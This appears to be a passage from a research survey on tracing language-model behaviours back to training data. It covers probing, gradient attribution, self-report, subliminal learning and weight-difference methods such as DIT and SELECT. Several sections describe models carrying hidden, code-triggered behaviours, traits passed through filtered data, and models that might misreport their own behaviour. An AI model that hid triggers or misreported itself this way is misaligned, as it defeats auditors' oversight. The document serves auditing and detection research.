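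When the training and test examples are the same type of task, probing and gradients agree fairly well. Across task types they hardly agree, with correlations between 0.07 and 0.21. In the last column, dot products predict the effect of a real gradient step about as well across task types as within one, which supports the approximation in step 6. The mismatch across task types is instead between the prompt and the gradient step, which should match under the hypothesis in step 5. Even on Alpaca, this link is weaker than the first column suggests, since the correlation between probing and the gradient step is only 0.36 for Llama.

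Within one task type, agreement between probing and gradients fell as the training and test examples became less alike. When the task types differed, choosing examples with more similar content did not restore the agreement. Jiao and colleagues also compared the two methods on a small transformer trained to solve linear regression problems. There, the agreement broke down as they put more examples in the prompt, possibly because examples can have effects as a group that they don't have individually.

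This weakens the case for using probing to trace unexpected behaviours. In the OLMo case, the suspected training examples might be harmless pairs about formatting, while the behaviour is compliance with harmful requests. Probing has the least support when the cause and the behaviour are this dissimilar. Probing also disagrees with the one-step score, which measures what a single training step on the example does to the model, so error in the gradient estimates does not fully explain the disagreement.

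Jiao and colleagues also compared the methods by training on the data each one chose. They grouped the Alpaca examples by probing score, formed groups of the same sizes from the gradient ranking, and fine-tuned Pythia-1b on 700 random examples from each group. GPT-4 Turbo then compared each fine-tuned model's responses with those of the original Pythia-1b on the 805 instructions in the AlpacaEval benchmark. The table shows how often GPT-4 Turbo preferred the fine-tuned model.

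| Probing score of the group | Chosen by probing | Chosen by gradient dot product |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 or below | 56.7% | 54.5% |
| Above 0.5 | 62.1% | 62.1% |
| Above 0.8 | 61.4% | 64.0% |
| Above 0.85 | 62.3% | 63.0% |
| Above 0.9 | 51.8% | 56.0% |

With 805 instructions, each figure has a sampling error of nearly two points, so most of the differences between the methods could be due to chance. The last row is more surprising, because the examples that scored highest on probing produced a worse model than those that scored 0.5 or below, and the top gradient group also did poorly. A very high score is evidently not a reliable sign of useful data. As with LESS, choosing data that improve a model is a different task from finding the data that caused a behaviour.

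Later work has improved probing as a way to select data. In *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?*, Han and Huang (2026) test each candidate on related examples instead of one fixed set and take into account how much it helps. They fine-tuned two models on the best 10% of two datasets and had a judge compare the answers with those of models trained on the full datasets. Their method beat the original one-shot score in all four comparisons. In three of the four, it also narrowly beat a simpler measure, how little the instruction helps the model predict the response. They didn't test a gradient method, so their results don't show whether probing or gradient methods select better data.

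*Can Gradient Descent Simulate Prompting?* (Zhang, Choshen and Andreas, 2025) bears more directly on the hypothesis. Zhang and colleagues gave a 1-billion-parameter Llama model a passage, either in the prompt or by taking one gradient step on it, and then tested the model on the content. On SQuAD, a set of reading-comprehension questions, the model answered 87.7% correctly with the passage in the prompt and 47.3% after the gradient step. On predicting the next word of Wikipedia text, its accuracy was 43.0% with the prompt and 29.1% after the step. Special training on the correct answers, designed to make a single gradient step more effective, raised accuracy after the step to 58.6% on SQuAD and 37.2% on Wikipedia, still below the accuracy with the passage in the prompt.

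Even if a prompt has a stronger effect than a gradient step, the two are unlikely to rank examples in the same order, because they differ on facts stated in reverse. A model that reads in its prompt that Evan Armstrong was the first person on Mars can complete the sentence "The first person to walk on Mars is". A gradient step on the same statement is much less effective at teaching the model to do this. Probing would therefore credit the statement with an answer that training on it may not produce. Grosse and colleagues' results on word order suggest that a human reader would make the same mistake.

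### Asking the fine-tuned model about itself

*Tell Me About Yourself* (Betley et al., 2025) showed that fine-tuned models can sometimes describe their new behaviour without having been trained to describe themselves. In one of its cases, recounted in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), a model fine-tuned on insecure code stated "The code I write is insecure".

Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) repeated three of these tests on open models in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*. They fine-tuned one model to prefer risky gambles, one to write insecure code, and others to play a game in which the model tries to make a person say a secret word. They then asked the models questions such as "Do you write secure or insecure code?" and measured how often the answers correctly described the trained behaviour. With LoRA applied throughout the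 model, the answers were correct 100% of the time for gambling, 82% for code, and 72% and 68% for the two secret words. Models can also report finer detail. According to *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), Plunkett and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to make choices using randomly generated weights for different attributes, and the model reported those weights accurately.

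These results are impressive, but the questions make the task much easier. Asking whether code is secure or insecure tells the model which trait matters, and a random guess between two options is right half the time. Someone investigating an unknown behaviour doesn't know which question to ask.

It is also unclear how much self-knowledge the answers involve. Bozoukov and colleagues reproduced nearly the whole effect by adding one fixed vector to the model's activations. A vector that makes a model favour risky choices may also make it more likely to use the word "risk". *Emergent Introspective Awareness* takes a similar result on gambling as a sign of introspection. This matters for an audit mainly because an answer that is only a side effect of the behaviour may fail when the behaviour is harder to put into words.

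*Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026) extends the evidence to a case closer to safety work. Misaligned models rated themselves as more harmful, and the ratings moved back after further training realigned them. The paper also warns that a model capable of deception could misreport its behaviour. *Introspection Adapters* (2026) calls untrained self-description unreliable, and both it and *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (Kutsyk and Zieliński, 2026) train adapters to improve it. But *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) found that fine-tuning models to predict their own behaviour improved their predictions and also changed the behaviour.

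Even a perfect self-description identifies only a trait, not the training examples behind it. It may be most useful as a source of hypotheses, since an investigator who learns that a model prioritizes formatting can add that to a judge's rubric.

### Causes that a reader cannot see

The main objection to reading the data is that a reader can find only what the text shows. A reader could therefore miss the cause of subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from data that seem unrelated to it. Cloud and colleagues, who discovered the effect in 2025, told a "teacher" model that it loved owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They removed any output that referred to the trait, then fine-tuned a "student" copy of the same model on the rest. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) recounts that the student named owls as its favourite animal 48 percentage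 points more often than before. Broad misalignment passed through numbers in the same way.

Prose might reveal a trait that numbers would hide, so Gisler and colleagues tested prose. They instructed GPT-4.1 nano to love a particular animal and had it paraphrase sentences on subjects such as microscopes. An LLM judge scored how faithful each paraphrase was to the original and kept only those that scored above 0.95 out of 1. Keyword filters removed mentions of the animal. A second judge rejected only about 2% of what the first had accepted. Gisler and colleagues then fine-tuned the same model on 10,000 of the remaining paraphrases and compared it with a copy trained on paraphrases from a teacher without the instruction.

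The preference for dolphins rose by 19.1 percentage points and for eagles by 11.1. The preferences for elephants and wolves each rose by less than 3 points, and the result for owls was not statistically significant. Even when a dolphin-loving teacher paraphrased sentences attacking dolphins, such as claims that they are vicious bullies, the paraphrases raised the preference for dolphins by 18.1 points. An LLM judge asked to rank examples by how likely they are to make a model love dolphins would presumably put these at the bottom.

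The judges in this experiment were checking paraphrases for faithfulness, not looking for the cause of a preference. *From Data to Behavior* (2026) claims more directly that neither leading language models nor human annotators can effectively identify such signals before training. In preference data, the text may not contain the signal at all. *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (2026) found that a biased evaluator can shift a student model's behaviour just by choosing which of two responses to mark as preferred.

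In-context probing might escape the objection, because it measures how a text affects a model, which doesn't require anyone to understand the text. Number sequences do affect models through the prompt. One explanation, token entanglement, is that particular numbers and animal names are linked inside the model, so making one more likely also makes the other more likely. *Subliminal Prompting Beyond Static Geometry* (2026) cautions that such a link can mean several different things. It also found that an apparent reversal of the effect in two models disappeared once the analysis compared only numbers with the same token count. Probing still might not rank subliminal examples correctly, and it would probably have to use the affected model or a close relative, which gives up part of the advantage of needing no access.

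Gradient methods should do well here, since they ignore meaning. Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?*, using number sequences with three models and three animals per model. They ranked the data, trained one student on the top tenth and another on the bottom tenth, and compared how often each named the animal. They divided the difference by the effect of fine-tuning on all the data, so a score of 1 means complete separation and 0 means none.

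Ranking individual tokens with EK-FAC gave values between 0.25 and 1.30. For one model's preference for dogs, the top 10% of tokens produced the same effect as the whole dataset. Ranking whole examples worked much less well. EK-FAC's results were indistinguishable from zero in three of the nine cases, and on the largest model, with 7 billion parameters, every method's results were close to zero except for the dog preference. Plain cosine similarity between gradients was weaker still. At the token level, a baseline that looks for tokens on which teachers with different preferences would disagree usually did better, but it requires those other teachers, which an investigator of a real incident may not have. Gradient methods can therefore find causes that no reader could see, but not reliably.

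*Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) proposes looking at changes in the weights instead. It assumes that a teacher's trait pushes the student's weights in the same direction in every dataset, while the effects of the tasks vary. Averaging the changes over many datasets would then leave mostly the trait's effect.

### How far the objection reaches

Defenders of reading the data can answer that subliminal learning is rare and fragile. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) found that the effect disappears when training updates all the weights. With LoRA, it depends on the rank, a setting that controls the size of the added matrices. A Qwen model trained on numbers from a wolf-loving teacher mentioned wolves in 21% of its answers at rank 8, 50% at rank 32 and 22% at rank 256, compared with 9% before training. The effect also largely depends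 on using the same system prompt (the standing instructions given before a conversation) in training and testing. With no system prompt in the test, the figure at rank 32 fell from 50% to 13%.

This weakens the objection but doesn't remove it. Many developers use LoRA, and it is not unusual for a model to run with the system prompt it was trained with. The effect can also be very strong, with wolves appearing in up to 98% of answers when Nief and colleagues trained and tested with a system prompt that named ChatGPT instead of Qwen. It is also unclear whether the explanation covers the results on GPT-4.1 nano, because OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works.

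A better reply is that these experiments are designed to remove every visible clue. Gisler and colleagues accept that their filtering is not typical and that real data would probably mention the trait openly, which a reader could find. They also suggest checking which model produced the data and testing that model for unwanted traits. This would help when a developer knows the source, and it doesn't require finding the signal in the text.

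## The case for comparing weights before and after training

Training changes a model's behaviour only by changing its weights, so the difference between the weights before and after training contains the whole effect of training. This holds even when the training data looks harmless and a reader could not find the cause in it, as when a model trained on number sequences learns to prefer owls.

An investigator can also often compute this difference without the training data. *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights* (Morris, Yin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Llama 3. Meta released the model's weights from before and after instruction tuning, but not the data it used in between. Methods that rank training examples can't be used without that data, but an investigator can still download both sets of weights and subtract one from the other.

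The difference in weights is only the total of the changes made during training, though. If one training example raises a weight by 0.3 and a later one lowers it by 0.3, the difference shows neither, although deleting one of them would have changed the model. Different datasets can also produce nearly the same total.

The difference between a model's weights before and after training consists of billions of numbers, which nobody can read directly. To interpret it, some researchers have tried to describe in words what the model learned, and others have tried to work out what data it learned from.

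### Training a model to describe its own change

Goel and colleagues' method, Diff Interpretation Tuning (DIT), relies on the fact that it is easy to produce a weight change with a known description, even though it is hard to describe an unknown one.

1. Pick a description, such as the topic "Harry Potter", and have a language model write responses in the manner of a fan of that topic.
2. Fine-tune the original model on those responses. This produces a weight difference with a known label.
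3. Repeat this with thousands of other topics.
4. Train one LoRA adapter on all the fine-tuned models together. Each training example attaches the adapter to one of these models and asks "What topic were you trained on?" Training adjusts only the adapter, to make the correct label more probable.
5. Attach the finished adapter to a fine-tuned model that played no part in its training, and ask the same question.

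In symbols, let M be the original weights, δᵢ the i-th weight difference, yᵢ its label, q the question and A the adapter. Training minimises the average over i of

−log P(yᵢ | q, M + δᵢ + A).

The adapter and the question are the same every time, so only δᵢ can account for different answers. Because the weight changes are added together, one can also think of M + A as a separate interpreter model that takes the weight difference as its input.

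The first of two tests used hidden topics. Goel and colleagues made 4,760 fine-tuned versions of each model, trained the adapter on 4,660 of them and kept 100 for testing. Every version had its own topic and a secret three-digit code. If a user's message began with the right code, a model with the topic "NBA" would compare language models to basketball stars. If the code was wrong or missing, it answered normally, because the fine-tuning penalised any departure from the original model's outputs in those cases.

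As baselines, Goel and colleagues asked each fine-tuned model, without the adapter, either the direct question or 20 ordinary questions. Another language model then guessed the topic from the answers. The researchers also tried the 20 questions with the secret code in front, though an investigator would not normally know the code. An LLM judge scored each guess from 1 (unrelated) to 5 (nearly identical to the true topic). The table gives the average scores.

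| Model | Direct question | 20 questions | 20 questions with the code | DIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 1.17 | 2.12 | 4.66 | 4.29 |
| Qwen3-4B | 1.21 | 1.38 | 4.73 | 4.76 |
| Qwen3-8B | 1.08 | 1.82 | 4.72 | 4.71 |
| Gemma3-1B | 1.17 | 1.46 | 4.62 | 4.14 |
| Gemma3-4B | 1.12 | 1.55 | 4.62 | 4.82 |

DIT did about as well without the code as questioning did with it. Goel and colleagues also let an agent based on GPT-5.1 query the original and fine-tuned models up to 20 times, but the agent did worse than the fixed 20 questions. They suspect its questions were less like those in the fine-tuning data, and so less likely to set off the behaviour by accident.

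The method needs many practice models. On Qwen3-4B, the average score was 1.60 with 18 practice models, 3.24 with 72 and 4.17 with 291. But each took less than a minute on one graphics processor and cost under three cents, not counting text generation.

The second test involved recovering a whole sentence. Goel and colleagues fine-tuned each model on 100 news stories that expanded on one headline without stating it, then trained a new adapter to recover the headline. DIT scored 4.22 on Qwen3-4B and 4.56 on Gemma3-4B. The best baseline, which had the fine-tuned model write a story and another model summarise it, scored 3.65 and 4.11. DIT's advantage was much smaller than in the first test because these models did not hide what they had learned.

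Some of the wrong answers would mislead an investigator. One headline reported that a coalition had won the removal of armed officers from school campuses, but in the adapter's version the coalition removed school uniforms. Another reported that officials had taken money from library renovations to repair roads, but in the adapter's version the road repairs suffered. Both answers read as fluently as the correct ones, so an investigator without the data would have to check each description against the model's behaviour.

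### Where the descriptions fail

The adapters gave little or no benefit outside the kind of change they had trained on. The topic adapter scored 1.25 on Qwen3-4B and 1.08 on Gemma3-4B when describing the news models, and the news adapter scored 1.22 and 1.16 on the hidden topics. Asking the models directly, with no adapter, gave nearly the same results. Goel and colleagues attribute this to the small size and narrow range of the training data and hope that more variety will help. Until it does, an investigator has to guess what kind of change to expect before training an adapter, a problem similar to that of writing a rubric for an LLM judge.

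DIT also failed to identify when a behaviour occurs. Goel and colleagues trained adapters to report the secret code instead of the topic, and the adapters got 0 out of 100 right on each of the five models. Random guessing among the 1,000 possible codes would be expected to do about as well. The researchers suggest, in an explanation they call partly speculative, that a model can contain a detector that recognises the code without containing an easy way to recover the code from the detector. Similarly, a password system that stores only a scrambled version of each password can recognise the right password but can't easily recover it.

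This is a serious limitation in the OLMo case. A description that reported the model's compliance with harmful requests but not the formatting instructions that triggered it would omit the clue to which training pairs were responsible.

Results were also less consistent when fine-tuning had updated all the weights. An adapter trained only on LoRA changes scored 4.58 on fully fine-tuned versions of Gemma3-4B but 2.75 on those of Qwen3-4B. The 20 questions with the code still scored 4.53 on the Qwen models, so these models had learned their topics.

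DIT's adapter may have learned to interpret activations rather than read the weights directly, since it runs inside the fine-tuned model, where the changed weights produce changed activations. Goel and colleagues do not settle this question. The answer would not change DIT's scores, but it affects whether evidence about activations also applies to DIT.

### Reading activations and outputs instead

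Several other methods compare a model before and after training without examining the weights. They run both versions on the same text and look at what differs, so they are alternatives to weight inspection.

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran the original and fine-tuned versions of a model on 10,000 samples of general text unrelated to the fine-tuning. They subtracted one version's middle-layer activations from the other's for the first five tokens and averaged the differences at each position. They translated the average difference into related words, and also added a magnified copy of it to the fine-tuned model's activations as it wrote, which exaggerates whatever fine-tuning introduced. With this addition, a model trained on risky financial advice began to write about tripling the risk when asked for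 a clean joke about a barista and a quantum physicist.

Minder and colleagues tried this on 33 fine-tuned models and gave the activation results to an agent based on GPT-5, which could also send five prompts to both versions of each model. The agent identified the general aim of the fine-tuning for 91% of the models, compared with 39% for an agent that had 50 prompts but no activation results. For a model that had learned a preference for cats from number sequences, the first agent found the preference without sending any prompts, which supports the argument for examining the model itself.

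*Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) needs only the models' logits, the scores a model gives to every possible next token before turning them into probabilities. At each position in a sample of ordinary text, it lists the tokens whose scores fine-tuning raised most, then finds the tokens that appear on these lists most often. The lists can reveal more than the model's answers because a token's score can rise sharply while the token remains too improbable for the model to write.

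They can also group tokens that often rise together. On a model that had learned false facts about both cake baking and comments in Python code, one group consisted of baking terms and another mostly of coding terms. A third consisted almost entirely of fragments in capital letters from the headings of the fine-tuning documents. The lists thus include incidental features of the data and do not show which features matter for a behaviour.

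### Whether narrow fine-tuning makes the task too easy

Nearly all of this evidence comes from models fine-tuned on a single subject. Minder and colleagues argue that such models are unusually easy to interpret. When every training example is about cakes, a model can lower its loss by always favouring cakes, even when the prompt doesn't mention them.

To test this, they removed the average activation difference from three fine-tuned models as the models processed text. All three got worse at predicting the fine-tuning data and two got better at predicting ordinary text, as expected if the difference reflected overfitting. The third model's result on ordinary text was unclear because replacing its activations in any direction did some harm.

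Adding one unrelated document to the fine-tuning data for every ten relevant ones weakened the traces considerably, and with equal amounts the agents could no longer reliably identify even the general aim. Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left few traces or none. The OLMo preference data also covered many subjects, so success with the narrow models may not carry over to it.

Kocher and colleagues' method, which uses logits, found more relevant tokens than the activation method at every mixture they tried, up to two unrelated documents for each relevant one, and it helped the agent more. Fine-tuning still left a signal in the models trained on diluted data, but the activation method mostly missed it.

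Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) tested the objection more systematically in *The Model Organism Lottery*. In this field, a model organism is a model that researchers have deliberately given an odd or harmful behaviour to study it. The team trained 61 of these from 1-billion-parameter versions of OLMo 2 and Gemma 3, with three harmless quirks: false beliefs about baking, a preference for Italian food, and a tendency to bring up submarines in military contexts.

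Szablewski and colleagues used seven training recipes. In the most realistic one, they worked examples of the quirk into OLMo's original preference data and reran that whole stage of training. The other six fine-tuned a finished model, using different methods, with or without unrelated data. They adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. Otherwise the quirk might be easier to detect in some models just because it was stronger in them.

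Even so, the quirk was much easier to find in some models than in others. The realistic recipe gave the lowest or second-lowest score for nearly every quirk and base model, both with the magnified activation differences that Minder and colleagues used and with activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. The ranking of the other recipes changed from quirk to quirk. Reshuffling the training data made little difference for the one quirk they retested, so chance in training probably doesn't explain the variation.

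They also trained another 96 models on text written by a model that already had the quirk. To rule out subliminal learning, they always used a different base model from that of the model that wrote the text. Oracles identified the quirk 41.1% of the time in the original trained models and 16.3% of the time in the models trained on their text. When the original model had acquired its quirk through DPO, oracles identified it in the second model only 5.6% of the time.

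One of their findings contradicts Minder and colleagues. In eight comparisons on OLMo, mixing in an equal amount of unrelated data made the oracles substantially less accurate twice, substantially more accurate twice, and about equally accurate four times, so dilution evidently does not always hide a quirk. More broadly, a method's score on one fine-tuned model is a poor predictor of its score on another, even if the two behave alike. These were small models with harmless quirks, and a larger model with a harmful behaviour could be easier or harder to read.

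Szablewski and colleagues tested only methods that read activations, so their results count against DIT by analogy. The analogy is fairly close, because all of Goel and colleagues' test models were trained on narrow data, either 270 pairs about one topic or 100 versions of one story. By contrast, OLMo's preference data changed many behaviours at once. Goel and colleagues accept that real weight differences are often more complex than those in their tests.

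The hidden-topic models used to test DIT were trained to match the original model's outputs whenever the code was missing, which should have suppressed the constant leaning towards one subject that Minder and colleagues describe. DIT still found the topics. This only partly answers the objection, because each weight difference still encoded little besides one topic and one code. Szablewski and colleagues have released their models and data, so a direct test of DIT on the realistic recipe now seems feasible.

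### Finding text that would produce the same change

A weight difference might also reveal something about the training data. Morris and colleagues note that a model with a trillion parameters takes up 2 terabytes, while the data for fine-tuning it may take up less than a gigabyte. The weights therefore have ample room for information about the data, although that information may not be extractable.

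SELECT searches a public collection of text for examples that would move the original model towards the fine-tuned one. It does not try to reconstruct the examples used for fine-tuning.

1. Have the fine-tuned model label every text in the collection. For a news classifier, these labels would be categories such as sport or business.
2. Blend the original and final weights in different proportions to create artificial checkpoints, since the real ones are not available.
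3. At each checkpoint, compute the gradient of the loss on every labelled text. To save computation, use only the last layer and compress each gradient to 4,096 numbers.
4. Compare each gradient with the remaining distance to the final weights. If θ is the checkpoint and θ_final the fine-tuned model, the score of text x is −∇L(x, θ)ᵀ(θ_final − θ). The minus sign, which Morris and colleagues leave out of their printed formula, is there because a training step moves the weights against the gradient.
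5. Choose texts one at a time, each time taking the one that best brings the combined push of the chosen texts into line with the weight difference.

Step 5 matters because the texts with the highest individual scores can make a poor set. Suppose the weight difference is (1, 1). Texts P and P′ are near-copies that each change the weights by (3, 1), and text Q changes them by (0, 2). The individual scores are 4, 4 and 2, so P and P′ rank highest. Together they change the weights by (6, 2), which moves the first weight three times as far as the second. P and Q together change them by (3, 3), which is in the same direction as the weight difference.

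This depends on comparing directions. Morris and colleagues write their objective as a plain sum of scores, which is always maximised by choosing the highest-scoring texts. Their implementation presumably rescales the vectors, because its results differ greatly from taking the top scores.

In the main experiment, GPT-2 medium was fine-tuned on 10,000 examples of a classification task. SELECT then chose 1,000 of 10,000 Wikipedia passages, and a fresh copy of the original model was trained on those. The table shows the accuracy of the resulting classifiers.

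| Task | Random passages | Highest individual scores | SELECT | Real training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News (4 news topics) | 65.6% | 48.0% | 80.1% | 88.3% |
| DBPedia (14 subjects) | 40.2% | 20.5% | 59.9% | 88.0% |
| IMDB (positive or negative film reviews) | 55.2% | 53.2% | 63.8% | 80.9% |

SELECT closed nearly two thirds of the gap between random passages and the real data on AG News, about two fifths on DBPedia and a third on IMDB. Choosing the passages with the highest individual scores did worse than choosing at random on every task, probably because it picked many similar passages. The random baseline also draws on the weights, because the fine-tuned model labelled its passages.

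Morris and colleagues also fine-tuned two Llama 3.2 models on general web text and measured the results by perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. For the 3-billion-parameter model, perplexity was 3.31 with random text, 2.30 with SELECT and 2.01 with the real data. For the 1-billion-parameter model, gradients added almost nothing, since SELECT reached 2.61 and the much simpler rule of choosing the texts with the lowest perplexity reached 2.63.

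The collection also has to contain suitable text. In a separate comparison, SELECT reached 79.2% on AG News when selecting from Wikipedia passages and 36.3% when selecting from film reviews.

These results show that the weights can guide someone to a useful substitute for the missing data, but not that the substitute resembles the original. Morris and colleagues measured how far apart the selected and real texts were in meaning. On AG News, the distance was 1.07 for SELECT and 1.11 for random passages, and it fell to 0.685 when they replaced the selected texts entirely with real ones. So SELECT made considerable progress towards the original model's accuracy, but its texts were only slightly closer to the real data than random passages were. Someone investigating a harmful behaviour would learn what sort of text could teach it, but might be quite wrong about what text had actually taught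 it.

Results are better when the collection includes the real examples. As their share rose from about 10% to 90%, the selected data became more like the real data and the new classifier became more accurate. Some of this improvement would happen with random selection too, because a random sample from a collection that is 90% real data is mostly real data.

### Estimating the proportions of the data

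Huang and colleagues' more modest method, WARP, estimates only the proportions of different kinds of text in the fine-tuning data. The investigator must already know which kinds the data could contain and have labelled samples of each.

1. Blend the original and final weights at 15 evenly spaced points.
2. At each point, compute the gradient for every sample and measure how far a training step on that sample would move the model towards the final weights. This is the same score that SELECT uses, divided by the distance still to go.
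3. Rescale the scores at each point to run from 0 to 1, and average them for each kind of text.
4. Turn the averages into proportions that add up to 1. A fixed formula can do this. Alternatively, a small neural network can learn to do it from practice models with known proportions.

Huang and colleagues tested WARP on four labelled datasets, treating each class as a separate kind of text. For each dataset, they fine-tuned BERT and GPT-2 on 40 different mixtures of 5,000 examples. They compared WARP mainly with membership inference, which is used to estimate whether a particular example was in the training data. They counted an example as a member if its loss fell by more than a set amount between the original and final models, then added up the members of each class. The table gives the average error in the estimated proportions, so 0.05 means an average error of five percentage points per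 class. WARP's results are for the method of blending the weights that worked best in each case.

| Method | BERT | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Guess equal proportions | 0.154 | 0.154 |
| Membership inference | 0.063 | 0.141 |
| WARP with the fixed formula | 0.086 | 0.127 |
| WARP with a trained network | 0.046 | 0.104 |
| WARP with a trained network and real checkpoints | 0.074 | 0.121 |

With the trained network, WARP had the lowest average error on both models, but membership inference was more accurate on two of the four datasets for each model. The fixed formula was less accurate than membership inference on BERT. On GPT-2, the best result was only about a third better than guessing equal proportions.

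With the fixed formula, WARP uses nearly the same information as membership inference. Membership inference runs the original and final models and measures how much the loss on a sample falls between them. WARP scores the sample at evenly spaced points on a straight line from the original weights to the final ones, and each score is the rate at which the loss falls at that point. Averaging these rates and multiplying by the length of the line gives approximately the total fall. The match isn't exact because WARP rescales the scores before averaging them.

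The network also had the advantage of learning from 32 practice models whose proportions were known. Huang and colleagues did not train a similar network on the falls in loss, so the benefit may come largely from the practice models.

The artificial checkpoints gave better estimates than the real ones, which is also odd. Huang and colleagues suggest that real training is noisy and a straight line gives a smoother signal. They may be right, but then WARP's success is not evidence that it has recovered the path the model took.

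### How this relates to gradient attribution

SELECT and WARP both depend on gradients, so weight-space methods and gradient methods are not strict rivals. The connection is closest if training used plain gradient descent with a fixed learning rate η. The weight difference is then −η times the sum of all the gradients from training, one for each use of an example. Multiplying it by the negative gradient for a new text x gives

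η × (the sum of ∇L(x)ᵀ∇L(z) over every use of a training example z).

Each term is a dot product of two gradients, as in TracIn, but here the gradient for x comes from one checkpoint and each gradient for z comes from the step that used it. With the weight difference, one can compute the total without the training examples. This correspondence is less exact for models trained with Adam.

Gradient attribution compares training examples with one behaviour, while SELECT and WARP compare text with everything that training changed. If someone ranked OLMo's preference pairs by how well they matched the full weight difference, the top pairs would probably be typical of the whole dataset. Compliance with harmful requests was a small part of what the model learned, so the pairs responsible for it might rank anywhere. Gradient attribution is more useful when an investigator has the data and a specific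 behaviour to explain, and the weight difference is more useful when the data are missing or nobody yet knows what the model learned.

None of these studies compared gradient attribution with weight inspection as explanations of the same behaviour in the same fine-tuned model. Goel and colleagues compared DIT only with ways of questioning the model, and Morris and colleagues compared SELECT with simpler ways of choosing text. Huang and colleagues used membership inference and simple guesses as their baselines. Xiao and Aranguri's comparison on OLMo left out the weight difference.

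DIT and gradient methods could still be compared, even though DIT produces a description of a model and gradient methods rank training examples. An investigator could give DIT's description to an LLM judge as a rubric, have the judge rank the training examples, and delete the same number of top-ranked examples as for a gradient method before retraining. On OLMo, this would first require training an adapter on the effects of preference data, since the existing adapters do not transfer. The description would also have to mention the formatting instructions, which DIT might miss, since it failed to recover any of the secret codes.

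## How attribution methods are tested

Retraining a large model once per training example would take too much compute, so researchers test attribution methods in ways that need less. A method that does well on one test may do badly on another.

### Predicting the results of retraining

The test closest to the counterfactual definition uses retrained models, but each of them leaves out a large share of the data instead of a single example. Removing half the data has a bigger effect than removing one example, so it is easier to tell apart from chance. Researchers summarise the result as a linear datamodeling score:

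1. Draw many random subsets of the training data, each containing, say, half of the examples.
2. Train a model on each subset and measure the behaviour, for instance the log-probability of a harmful answer.
3. Predict the same quantity for each subset by adding up the attribution scores of the examples in it.
4. Rank the subsets by prediction and by measurement, and compute the rank correlation between the two orders.
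5. Repeat this for other answers and take the average.

For n subsets, let d be the difference between a subset's predicted rank and its actual rank. The rank correlation is

1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1)).

Suppose a method ranks four subsets 1, 2, 3 and 4, and results from the retrained models rank them 1, 3, 2 and 4. The squared differences add up to 2, so the score is 1 − 12/60 = 0.8.

Four subsets are far too few for this test. Of the 24 possible orders of four subsets, four give a score of 0.8 or more, so random guessing would score that high one time in six. According to *DATE-LM*, the test requires retraining hundreds of models, which makes it infeasible for larger language models.

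Even with enough subsets, a high score can mislead. In the earlier example, fifty nearly identical pairs all reward the same bad response. A random half of the data contains about 25 of them, and the chance that it contains none is about one in 10¹⁵. The test therefore practically never deletes all fifty, which is the deletion that would remove the behaviour. A low score can also mislead, because chance differences between training runs would keep even a perfect method below 1.

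Liu and colleagues instead removed single examples and controlled for chance by replaying the same training run. They trained three models, with 124 million to 7 billion parameters, on 512 short Wikipedia passages. They repeated each run 50 times, leaving out a different passage each time, and measured the change in loss on 64 other passages. The changes were so small that they used high numerical precision and turned off dropout, a source of randomness in training. On GPT-2, the formula that accounts for AdamW reached an average rank correlation of 0.845 with the measured changes, compared with 0.833 for a rival method, MAGIC.

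These figures are high, but each run had only 16 updates, and the errors of such formulas grow with the number of updates. The replay also measures a passage's effect in one particular run, and that effect might have been different if the data had been in a different order.

### Finding the passage that states a fact

Another test needs no retraining. Researchers take a fact that the model can state and check whether a method ranks passages stating that fact near the top. The usual measure is the mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 divided by the position of the highest-ranked correct passage, averaged over all the facts. If the first correct passages for three facts are in positions 1, 2 and 4, the result is (1 + 0.5 + 0.25) / 3 = 0.58.

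In the first quantitative benchmark, gradient methods were worse than word matching at finding the training sentences that state a given fact. Akyürek, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Tracing Factual Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data*, fine-tuned the language model mT5 on fill-in-the-blank examples made from Wikipedia sentences. They tested the methods on facts that the model got wrong before fine-tuning and right afterwards. BM25, which matches words and never uses the model, had a mean reciprocal rank of 0.78. TracIn reached 0.62 at best, similarity between activations 0.64, and the two combined 0.68. The gap was much smaller when measured by the share of all correct sentences ranked in the top ten, with BM25 at 61%, TracIn at 58% and the combination at 62%.

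To save computation, Akyürek and colleagues had the methods rank only a small set of candidates for each fact, which always included the correct sentences. Using this set instead of the full dataset made the task easier for TracIn and the activation method but did not change BM25's result.

The researchers suspected that BM25 had benefited because the query and the correct sentences often shared names. They also suspected that mT5 had probably seen many of the facts in pretraining, so fine-tuning had little left to teach it and the gradients were weak. They therefore repeated the test with invented facts about 5,000 invented entities, each with several names, such as "entity-4" and "IV-entity". This time TracIn had a perfect mean reciprocal rank of 1.00, against 0.88 for BM25. On average, 99.5% of TracIn's top ten results were correct, compared with 52% of BM25's.

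*FASTTRACK* (2024) found that BM25 did much worse after paraphrasing. TracIn had a similar weakness, since it missed training examples that contained the right fact but split it differently into question and answer.

A retrieval test is based on the assumption that a passage stating a fact caused the model's answer. Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) tested this assumption in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on C4, a collection of 365 million passages from the web, and used 5,415 prompts such as "Carleton College is located in the following country:". For each prompt, they took the ten passages a method ranked highest, trained the finished model for one step on each passage separately, and measured how much the probability of the correct answer rose.

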